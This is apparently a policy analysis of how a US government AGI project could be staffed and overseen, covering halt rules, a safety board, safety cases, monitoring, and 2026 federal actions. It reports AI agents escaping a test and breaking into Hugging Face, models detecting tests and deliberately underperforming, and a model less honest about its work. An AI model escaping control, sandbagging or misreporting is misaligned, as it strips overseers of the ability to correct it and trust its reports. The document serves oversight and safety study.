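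Excluding foreigners carries a security risk, because they may take what they know elsewhere. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist suspected of communist ties. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that top Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed, but more of those in China appear to be choosing not to come. A national project that excluded Chinese researchers would give them another reason to stay away.

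### Waivers and allied nationals

The government could exempt individuals from citizenship rules. Groves did this for Joseph Rotblat, who joined the British team while keeping his Polish citizenship. The Limited Access Authorization would need changes to be of much use, since it only covers information up to Secret and requires proof that no suitable citizen is available. A president could write a broader waiver for alignment researchers that required a full investigation and limited access to named systems.

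Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI staff, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. Faster citizenship would remove the legal barrier but not the family ties that concern investigators, so these staff would need vetting at least as thorough as that for other citizens.

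A project could also accept allied nationals cleared by their own governments. NATO provides a limited model. A citizen of a member country who works for a cleared American company can see the NATO secrets needed for a particular contract if their government vouches for them. Extending this to American AI secrets would help British or Canadian researchers but not Chinese ones. It would also make the project depend on its allies' vetting, as the Manhattan Project did with Fuchs.

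### Tiered access and work outside the core

Just Security recommends matching the depth of a background investigation to the harm a person could do. Most employees of an AI company would need only basic checks. People who used unreleased models or ran tests for dangerous biological or hacking abilities would face closer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards would get the most rigorous investigation. The company would also log employees' prompts and the models' answers.

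This proposal is for private companies, but a national project could use the same idea. Alignment researchers often need to run experiments on a model's weights but don't need to take a copy. The project could keep the weights on a locked-down system that returns only the results of approved experiments. This would reduce the risk from each researcher but slow down work that depends on exploring a model freely.

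Companies may need government help to vet employees. California law generally requires an employer that hires an outside firm for such checks to tell the employee and offer a copy of the report, which makes a confidential counterintelligence check difficult. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directed agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting. It also ordered work on a reserve of AI experts outside government who could advise on national security problems, but did not exempt them from clearance rules.

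Hastings-Woodhouse suggests doing some safety work outside the secret core. A team at a national laboratory could develop ways to verify an international agreement on AI, such as devices that monitor chips. The team could do most of this work without the project's models, so its members would need less stringent clearances. They could also collaborate with other countries.

Alignment research is harder to separate from classified work. Outsiders can study older or openly available models, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, but a serious failure might first appear in the project's newest system. The project's staff could try to reproduce the failure in a smaller, unclassified model and give that model to outside researchers. Non-citizens could then work on the problem, and independent critics could challenge the proposed fix. But if the failure appeared only in the most capable models, the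 project would have to rely on the people it had already cleared.

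## Safety rules proposed for a government project

If a project has to rely on the people it has already cleared, its safety depends on which of them can stop it and what happens after they do. Hastings-Woodhouse has probably proposed the most detailed rules for this, based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development and considers only how to make a centralized project less dangerous. Others have suggested individual rules, such as Harris and Harris's proposal to require joint approval of dangerous training runs, but she explains more fully who would decide what, and when.

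### Priorities and the seven features

Hastings-Woodhouse's priorities all concern whether the project should continue. She says it should keep measuring how hard alignment is. If methods for reducing deception still worked as models grew, that would be a hopeful sign, and if they kept failing, the project might be able to stop before a catastrophe. It should stay able to give up on building AGI quickly. It should also plan from the beginning for what the United States would do with AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She thinks this last task may prove impossible, in which case she would want the project to turn to diplomacy.

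She proposes seven features:

- Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities.
- Both junior staff and leaders could halt a training run, and every model would have to pass a series of checkpoints.
- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or refuse each step.
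- An audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division would track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises.
- A team outside the secret core would develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board would approve limits on how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work.

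Hastings-Woodhouse ties the reporting rule to computing power because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. She also wants staff to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

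Hastings-Woodhouse would have separate staffs estimate risk and decide what to do about it, since fear of a rival could lead the project's managers to underestimate the danger. A 1983 National Research Council report also warned that mixing the two tasks can distort the estimates, but it did not recommend fully separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other. She would also keep the geopolitics division apart from the people building the AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The division would write detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempted power grab inside the project.

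The limit on automated research could slow the project considerably. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, reviewing it might take 30 times as many hours, so a project with 50 reviewers would need 1,500. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard cap on the speedup. A strict cap would rule out much of Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes AI will speed up research more than tenfold.

### One model, from approval to use

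Suppose the project wants to train a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one. In pre-training, the model will learn from an enormous amount of text and other data. In post-training, developers will make it better at particular tasks and add safeguards.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the technical team must present a safety case to the board before pre-training begins and win approval from a supermajority. The proposal does not specify the size of the board or the supermajority. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, four members would have to vote yes, so any two could block the run.

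After pre-training, the team tests the model and returns to the board. Suppose the model can find serious flaws in software but cannot yet exploit them without help. The team must report this ability, but it falls below the level that requires a halt, and the board lets post-training begin.

Under the proposed rules, a junior engineer who notices that the model has tried to open a connection outside its test environment could have the run stopped without her manager's permission. She would call the point of contact, a senior employee on rotating duty, who would halt it. While on duty, this person would have no dealings with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

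A longer pause needs more senior approval. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, they forward the justification within several more hours to the board and a senior executive-branch official. Unless someone resolves the problem sooner, the board decides whether to extend the pause. To resume training, the team needs a new safety case and another supermajority vote. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hastily training the model not to repeat what the engineer saw, because it might learn to deceive people instead.

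If the team finds the cause, fixes it and finishes training, staff still cannot use the model until the board votes again. The board might let the model check code but not help design its successor. The safety case for this step must include an emergency plan for dangers that appear later.

After that, the team must return to the board each time it wants to give the model more data, more computing power or access to another system. The practical reason for going this slowly is that early tests can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests missed and that it discovered only when employees began using a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

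The president could also order a halt alone at any time, but could not restart a run without the board. Because the data center would have no outside connection, the halt order would have to go through the same point of contact.

### The institutions behind the design

Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, members must be respected experts in nuclear safety.

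That board can only advise. The Energy Department must give it access to nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gave the company's internal safety group a similar position, since OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject the group's recommendations.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the better model for binding power, because its five commissioners make rules that reactor operators must obey. The commission leaves most individual licenses to its regional licensing boards and makes the final decision in disputes. An AGI board would oversee a single project, so it could make the main decisions itself. It would have far more authority than the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which only advised.

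The NRC also has a process for "differing professional opinions." An employee who thinks a plant is unsafe can take the case to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal its decision. The process obliges the agency to work through the disagreement, whereas the channels at many agencies only inform leaders of it. Hastings-Woodhouse would open the AGI project's version to contractors and let a surrogate present the case so that the employee could stay anonymous.

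Inspectors general audit federal agencies from within. They can demand records, issue subpoenas and investigate complaints from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress through the secretary twice a year, and the public can read the reports within 60 days, except for parts that might endanger national security. These officials could expose a dangerous training run but not stop it. Few of their staff would understand such a run, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for AGI, like the one who monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan.

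For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The agency's computers sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. Such a system would warn the president quickly, but the president would not have to act on the warning.

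### Safety cases that nobody can write yet

Most of the design depends on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development too, so a team would have to justify training a model as well as releasing it. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would put the burden of proof on a model's makers, who would have to show that it is safe before turning it on, whereas ordinary testing lets a model go ahead unless someone finds a problem.

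Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability means the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control means it might be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness means it would behave well even if it could cause a catastrophe.
- Deference means that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest argument to support with tests, but a project that succeeded in building AGI could no longer use it. Control gets harder to show as models get better at escaping, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. To show trustworthiness, researchers must know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can recognize tests and deliberately do badly on them. Deference relies on advice from another AI system, and that advice would need its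 own safety case.

Numerical safety standards can be demanding. Nuclear reactor designers, for example, must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. For the AGI board to be 95% confident that a model would try to escape in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the model would have to complete about 30,000 independent test tasks without a single attempt. Even that would prove little if the model could tell the tests from real work. Nuclear engineers can calculate much of the risk from physics and the failure rates of parts, so they don't have to run thousands of reactors until one melts. AI researchers have no similar way to calculate the risk that a model will try to escape.

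A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The board would need to limit risk for the whole project as well as for each step, because accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of ten checkpoints would bring the total to nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

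Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, and may still be impossible when the project is ready to train such models. She would still require safety cases, and concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary." The pauses could last until researchers made breakthroughs whose timing is unpredictable, and a foreign rival might catch up in the meantime.

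She proposes that the project prepare to give up the race. If the board expected a long pause, the United States would tell China, offer it verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. She therefore wants a verification team from the start. She cites an estimate that researchers could build convincing prototypes of chips that enforce agreed limits after about 18 months of concentrated work, while RAND thought such technology might take several years to develop and deploy. The project might have to pause before this technology is ready, with no reliable way to prove to China that it had. The two countries could still develop verification tools together, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they tested ways to monitor underground nuclear explosions.

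### A president who disagrees with the board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its powers by law, so that a president could not simply ignore a refusal. But she does not discuss what would happen if the president replaced the members who refused. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made such replacements easier. Inspectors general are no better protected from removal in practice, since President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

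The voting rule affects how much damage loyal appointees would do. Suppose a model has a fatal flaw, each independent member of a five-person board has a 50% chance of noticing it, and members chosen for their loyalty always vote yes. The table compares a rule that requires four votes for approval with one that gives each member a veto.

| Loyal members | Chance of blocking the flawed model, four votes needed | Chance of blocking it, individual vetoes |
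|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 97% |
| 1 | 69% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |

Individual vetoes are much more robust, but they would also block more safe models. If each of five independent members had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, individual vetoes would block it 41% of the time, compared with 8% under the four-vote rule. These figures are illustrative and assume independence, but members who relied on the same test results would tend to make the same mistakes.

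Congress could make firing members less useful to a president by requiring four yes votes even when seats are empty. A president who fired a critic would then gain nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. None of this would work against a president whom Congress supported, because Congress could change the law.

The board would also have no say over many dangerous uses of a working system. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, partly to avoid giving a few experts too much power, and leaves strategic decisions to others. If the defense secretary ordered the AGI to make a list of protesters, the board could ask whether the system would stay under control while doing it, but not whether anyone should have such a list. She says concentration of power deserves serious attention but is outside her proposal's scope.

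### False alarms and sabotage

An employee with the power to halt a training run could misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version of her rule, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk-monitoring team would quickly decide. She thinks letting staff halt a run immediately is more cautious, because nobody can yet rule out a system becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes. Requiring a senior person to approve any pause longer than an hour limits the harm a saboteur could do. Someone who stopped a run for an hour every day would reduce the project's training time by about 4% and would soon attract attention.

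Toyota makes a similar trade-off by letting anyone on the production line pull a cord that stops the line while someone deals with a defect. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of OpenAI's rules, proposed giving each of four groups a "big red button" for emergencies. It cited the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA could launch in 1986 against engineers' advice because the engineers had no veto.

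The ability to stop an AI system is useful only if someone uses it in time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimated that the monitoring behind these alerts adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

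Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the system on its records of the July attack on Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Hastings-Woodhouse's chain of approvals would have been fast enough in that case. But OpenAI built the system after studying the attack, so the test was easier than a new incident would be. Thirty minutes would also be too long for the fastest scenarios she considers.

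### Dissent and retaliation

Many warnings come before there is anything to halt. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Under a process like the NRC's, the employees could have taken the dispute to a panel that did not answer to those executives. The panel might have agreed with the executives, but it would have had to give the concern a proper hearing.

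Anonymity would be harder to provide. If only six people had seen a test result, a surrogate could do little to hide which of them had complained.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who believed it was punishing them for their advocacy. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns were a factor, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and it would be even harder in a classified project, where officials could punish a critic by alleging a breach of secrecy and keep the evidence secret too. The legal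 protections Hastings-Woodhouse wants would most help people who stayed inside the approved channels.

### Who could serve on the board

The board would need people who understand how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Hastings-Woodhouse does not think a distinguished career in machine learning is enough. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Because the project might absorb many of the AI labs' employees, she would look for members at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and among people who test defense technology.

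On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

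These researchers will learn what a board member would need to know about frontier training, but they will also form working relationships with people the board might later have to overrule. Congress could bar members from having recent financial ties to the laboratories, but a strict rule would exclude many of the best candidates. The best available compromise might be a board that includes both people who have worked inside a laboratory and people who have spent their careers regulating aircraft or reactors.

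### OpenAI's version

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star," because new and complex behavior appears at each level of capability. OpenAI agreed with Hastings-Woodhouse on the standard and on how far researchers are from meeting it.

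卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of the guidelines. The table compares them with her design.

| | Hastings-Woodhouse | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Both stages of training, internal use and each new permission | Reinforcement learning runs |
| Who decides | A board created by Congress, by supermajority | A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
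| Internal criticism | Auditors and a panel for dissenters | A written dissent by someone from another team, which the training team must answer |
| Emergency halt | Any member of the technical staff, or the president | Automatic if nobody responds to a priority alert in time |
| Outside scrutiny | Inspectors general, with reports to Congress | Access for auditors, and public findings after serious incidents |

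A government project should copy OpenAI's written dissent requirement, which makes criticizing every safety case part of someone's job. Criticism would then not depend on an employee being brave enough to complain. The automatic halt would also help if the person on duty was asleep or unwilling to act. OpenAI's plan is weaker on independence because all three people with a veto work for the company whose training run they would stop.

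In his post on the guidelines, thezvi wanted to extend the veto to OpenAI's board and technical staff. He also worried about listing known risks and safeguards, since a very capable system might find a way around the safeguards that nobody had listed. He thought the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines did not cover the use of a finished model. By November 18, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from there to the public, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases, as Hastings-Woodhouse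 expected her own requirements to do.

OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments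 would have. A single national project would not need to compare laboratories, but its board would still need a measure of capability that the project's own staff could not adjust to get a model approved.

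## Safety terms in US steps toward directing frontier AI

From November 2025, the federal government took several steps that increased its influence over frontier AI, although no US law in 2026 let anyone approve or refuse a frontier training run, a power Hastings-Woodhouse wanted for her board. Some of these steps contain safety terms. Most of the terms concern hackers, spies and unreliable suppliers, and only a few deal with whether an AI system will obey the people in charge of it.

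### The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's AGI committee

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train scientific models and AI agents that could test hypotheses. It listed fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

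Trump's order does not tell the department to build AGI, and it does not address alignment or loss of control. Its protections are the usual ones for sensitive research, such as vetting users and securing data. They bind federal agencies, while companies take part by agreement.

In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million in early funding for the mission, roughly 0.03% of the $1 trillion in private funding that *Soft Nationalization* reports. It also signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies also supply much of the computing power. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia and Oracle agreed to help build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

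Congress addressed AGI more directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Congress required the defense secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, follow what rival countries are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and govern such systems and limit their risks. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027.

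Under the act, the committee's job is to plan for AGI, not to build it. The committee could recommend strict alignment standards for systems the military uses, but it cannot tell a laboratory how to train a model. The "AGI Preparedness Initiative" proposed to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would give the Pentagon's AI office more work of the same kind.

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Companies submit models under voluntary agreements, and CAISI can warn a company about a model but cannot block the model's release.

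Trump's next order, of June 2, 2026, set up another voluntary arrangement and gave its central task to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." In the full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Trump told the agencies to consult CAISI's parent agency but gave CAISI itself no role.

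A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The agencies had 60 days, or until August 1, to design the arrangement. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models, so a company could decline to participate without breaking any rule.

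Even if every company took part, the review could miss a model that was hard to control, because the threshold depends on hacking ability. A model that deceived its testers but was mediocre at hacking might not meet it. The review may also come too late, since a laboratory could lose control of a model long before it planned to release it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

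The June order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That is a sensible response to criminals, but computer crime laws generally require intent to gain unauthorized access, so they may not apply to a company whose agents attacked a target nobody had chosen.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a public version of its Mythos 5 model. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5's safeguards passed questions on subjects such as hacking and biology to another model, Opus 4.8.

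Fortune (2026) reported that the June 12 order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without permission. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality. The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans.

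The department's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. CNN reported that Amazon had found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). An administration official gave Axios a similar account but said the jailbreak was of Mythos. Axios also reported that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac. The jailbreak may therefore have given officials grounds for something they already wanted to do.

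Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

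Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence. Anthropic's broader objection is stronger. It suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a rule requiring the recall of any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiations. Lutnick wrote publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter seen by Bloomberg, he wrote that the company would cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for its later models, Ghaffary and Eastland reported. Anthropic also made four commitments, the first on access and evaluation before release, according to GovConWire. But neither side explained what had changed technically, so other developers could not tell what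 standard their own models had to meet.

OpenAI was affected within weeks. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, but it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default," NDTV Profit reported.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive against Anthropic the first known use of export controls of this kind. The directive gave officials something close to a veto over a model's release, without a published test or an independent board. Anthropic said it would support giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law made the process transparent and fair.

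The episode is weak evidence that the government would stop a model for being misaligned. Officials worried about what people might do with Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards, and none of these accounts suggests officials feared the model would escape its operators. When OpenAI's agents did escape the following month, the company itself decided what to pause.

### What the military means by control

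The government has been more specific about AI it uses itself. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On June 5, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security users. It aims for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries. It does not mention AGI, but its language on control is the most direct in any of these steps.

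The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means that people can watch what a system does, see the results, and correct it when necessary. To meet that standard, an agency's staff must be able to notice and stop a system that has begun to disobey.

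These terms mainly call for command reliability. The memorandum defines the purpose of the chain of command as accomplishing a "lawful objective," forbids unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders responsible for following the law. But it does not require a system to refuse an illegal order, so legal restraint depends on the people giving orders and their superiors.

Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods. Other officials had to plan secure computing facilities and a test range for national security AI, if Congress provided the money. The range could help alignment work by letting engineers watch how a model behaved on a realistic military network without connecting it to a real one. But the memorandum sets no minimum test score for deployment,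 and it also directs agencies to make the best models broadly available "without delay." If a test gave a worrying result, a commander could cite either the testing provisions or the instruction to avoid delay.

The rule on suppliers could make an accident harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might cut it off during a war. But a company that found a dangerous flaw after delivery could warn the military but could not switch the model off. Its military users would have to do that, and they might know much less about the flaw.

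Agencies can enforce these policies through contracts. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies, unless the agency's head grants a waiver of up to a year. The Pentagon could use this requirement against a supplier that kept restricting lawful uses and, as written, also against one whose models kept escaping their limits.

The memorandum replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024 and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Rescinding it removed an explicit prohibition but did not authorize anyone to hand those decisions to AI. Trump's officials had 90 days to write a new policy and a classified annex.

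NSPM-11 binds the agencies under the president, and he can change it at any time. Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce it. A contributor to a Council on Foreign Relations assessment argued that writing a policy into law turns it from a posture into a credible commitment. That is a good reason for Congress to codify the requirement for controllable systems.

### The White House Accord

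On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Trump called its commitments "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The commitments are meant to make the companies safer. The accord does not call for a government system or set a goal of building AGI.

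The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The order also called for a proposed federal definition of SI within 60 days, by November 28, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The new name makes official documents easy to misread, because a promise that America will lead in Super Intelligence refers to AI in general and does not necessarily commit the government to building superintelligence.

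Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- It will monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" and make sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and correct any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess them separately.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from both and make sure that someone fixes what they find.

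The accord's wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes it at length. Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as release, and it mentions alignment by name. Its promise about unintended hacking applies directly to what happened at Hugging Face that summer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step.

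But the companies did not agree on what would count as a failure. The accord sets no level of misalignment at which training must stop and does not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings. Business Standard points out that it also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. An auditor might report that a company's monitoring worked as designed while the model was becoming harder to control. If the auditor found something alarming, the company's directors would decide what to do.

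Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. The Federal Trade Commission might still bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not, but a company could also withdraw. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law later. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this reliance on self-policing with the June order, in which Trump had at least planned for the government to examine models before release.

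### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The force will defer to industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to officials cited by the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the force's charter directs it to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and to recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. The force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The administration could then extend the force or move its work to a permanent agency.

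At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability." It will ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study these risks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, will lead the study. "Model control" could include loss of control, but the White House did not say so in its account of the meeting or report any discussion of new laws or rules.

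CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the members divided the work among three committees. Kupor's deals with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Michael's will develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This work may prove the most useful for safety, but OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report would have to come with better monitoring. The protocols would also depend on the companies' willingness to follow them, unless officials found an existing law that made reporting compulsory.

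Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a separate group on carrying out the accord. Kupor suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still check compliance. He said officials would not simply take the companies' word that they had tested their models, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Independent government checks would improve on the accord, but Kupor was describing an idea the task force was still considering.

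He also argued against slowing down, because America's adversaries would continue. Clayton takes a similar view and thinks being first would help the country deal with AI's risks. This safety argument for racing has the same weakness as the China commission's version, since nothing in the force's charter, as reported, would require the United States to use a lead to pause.

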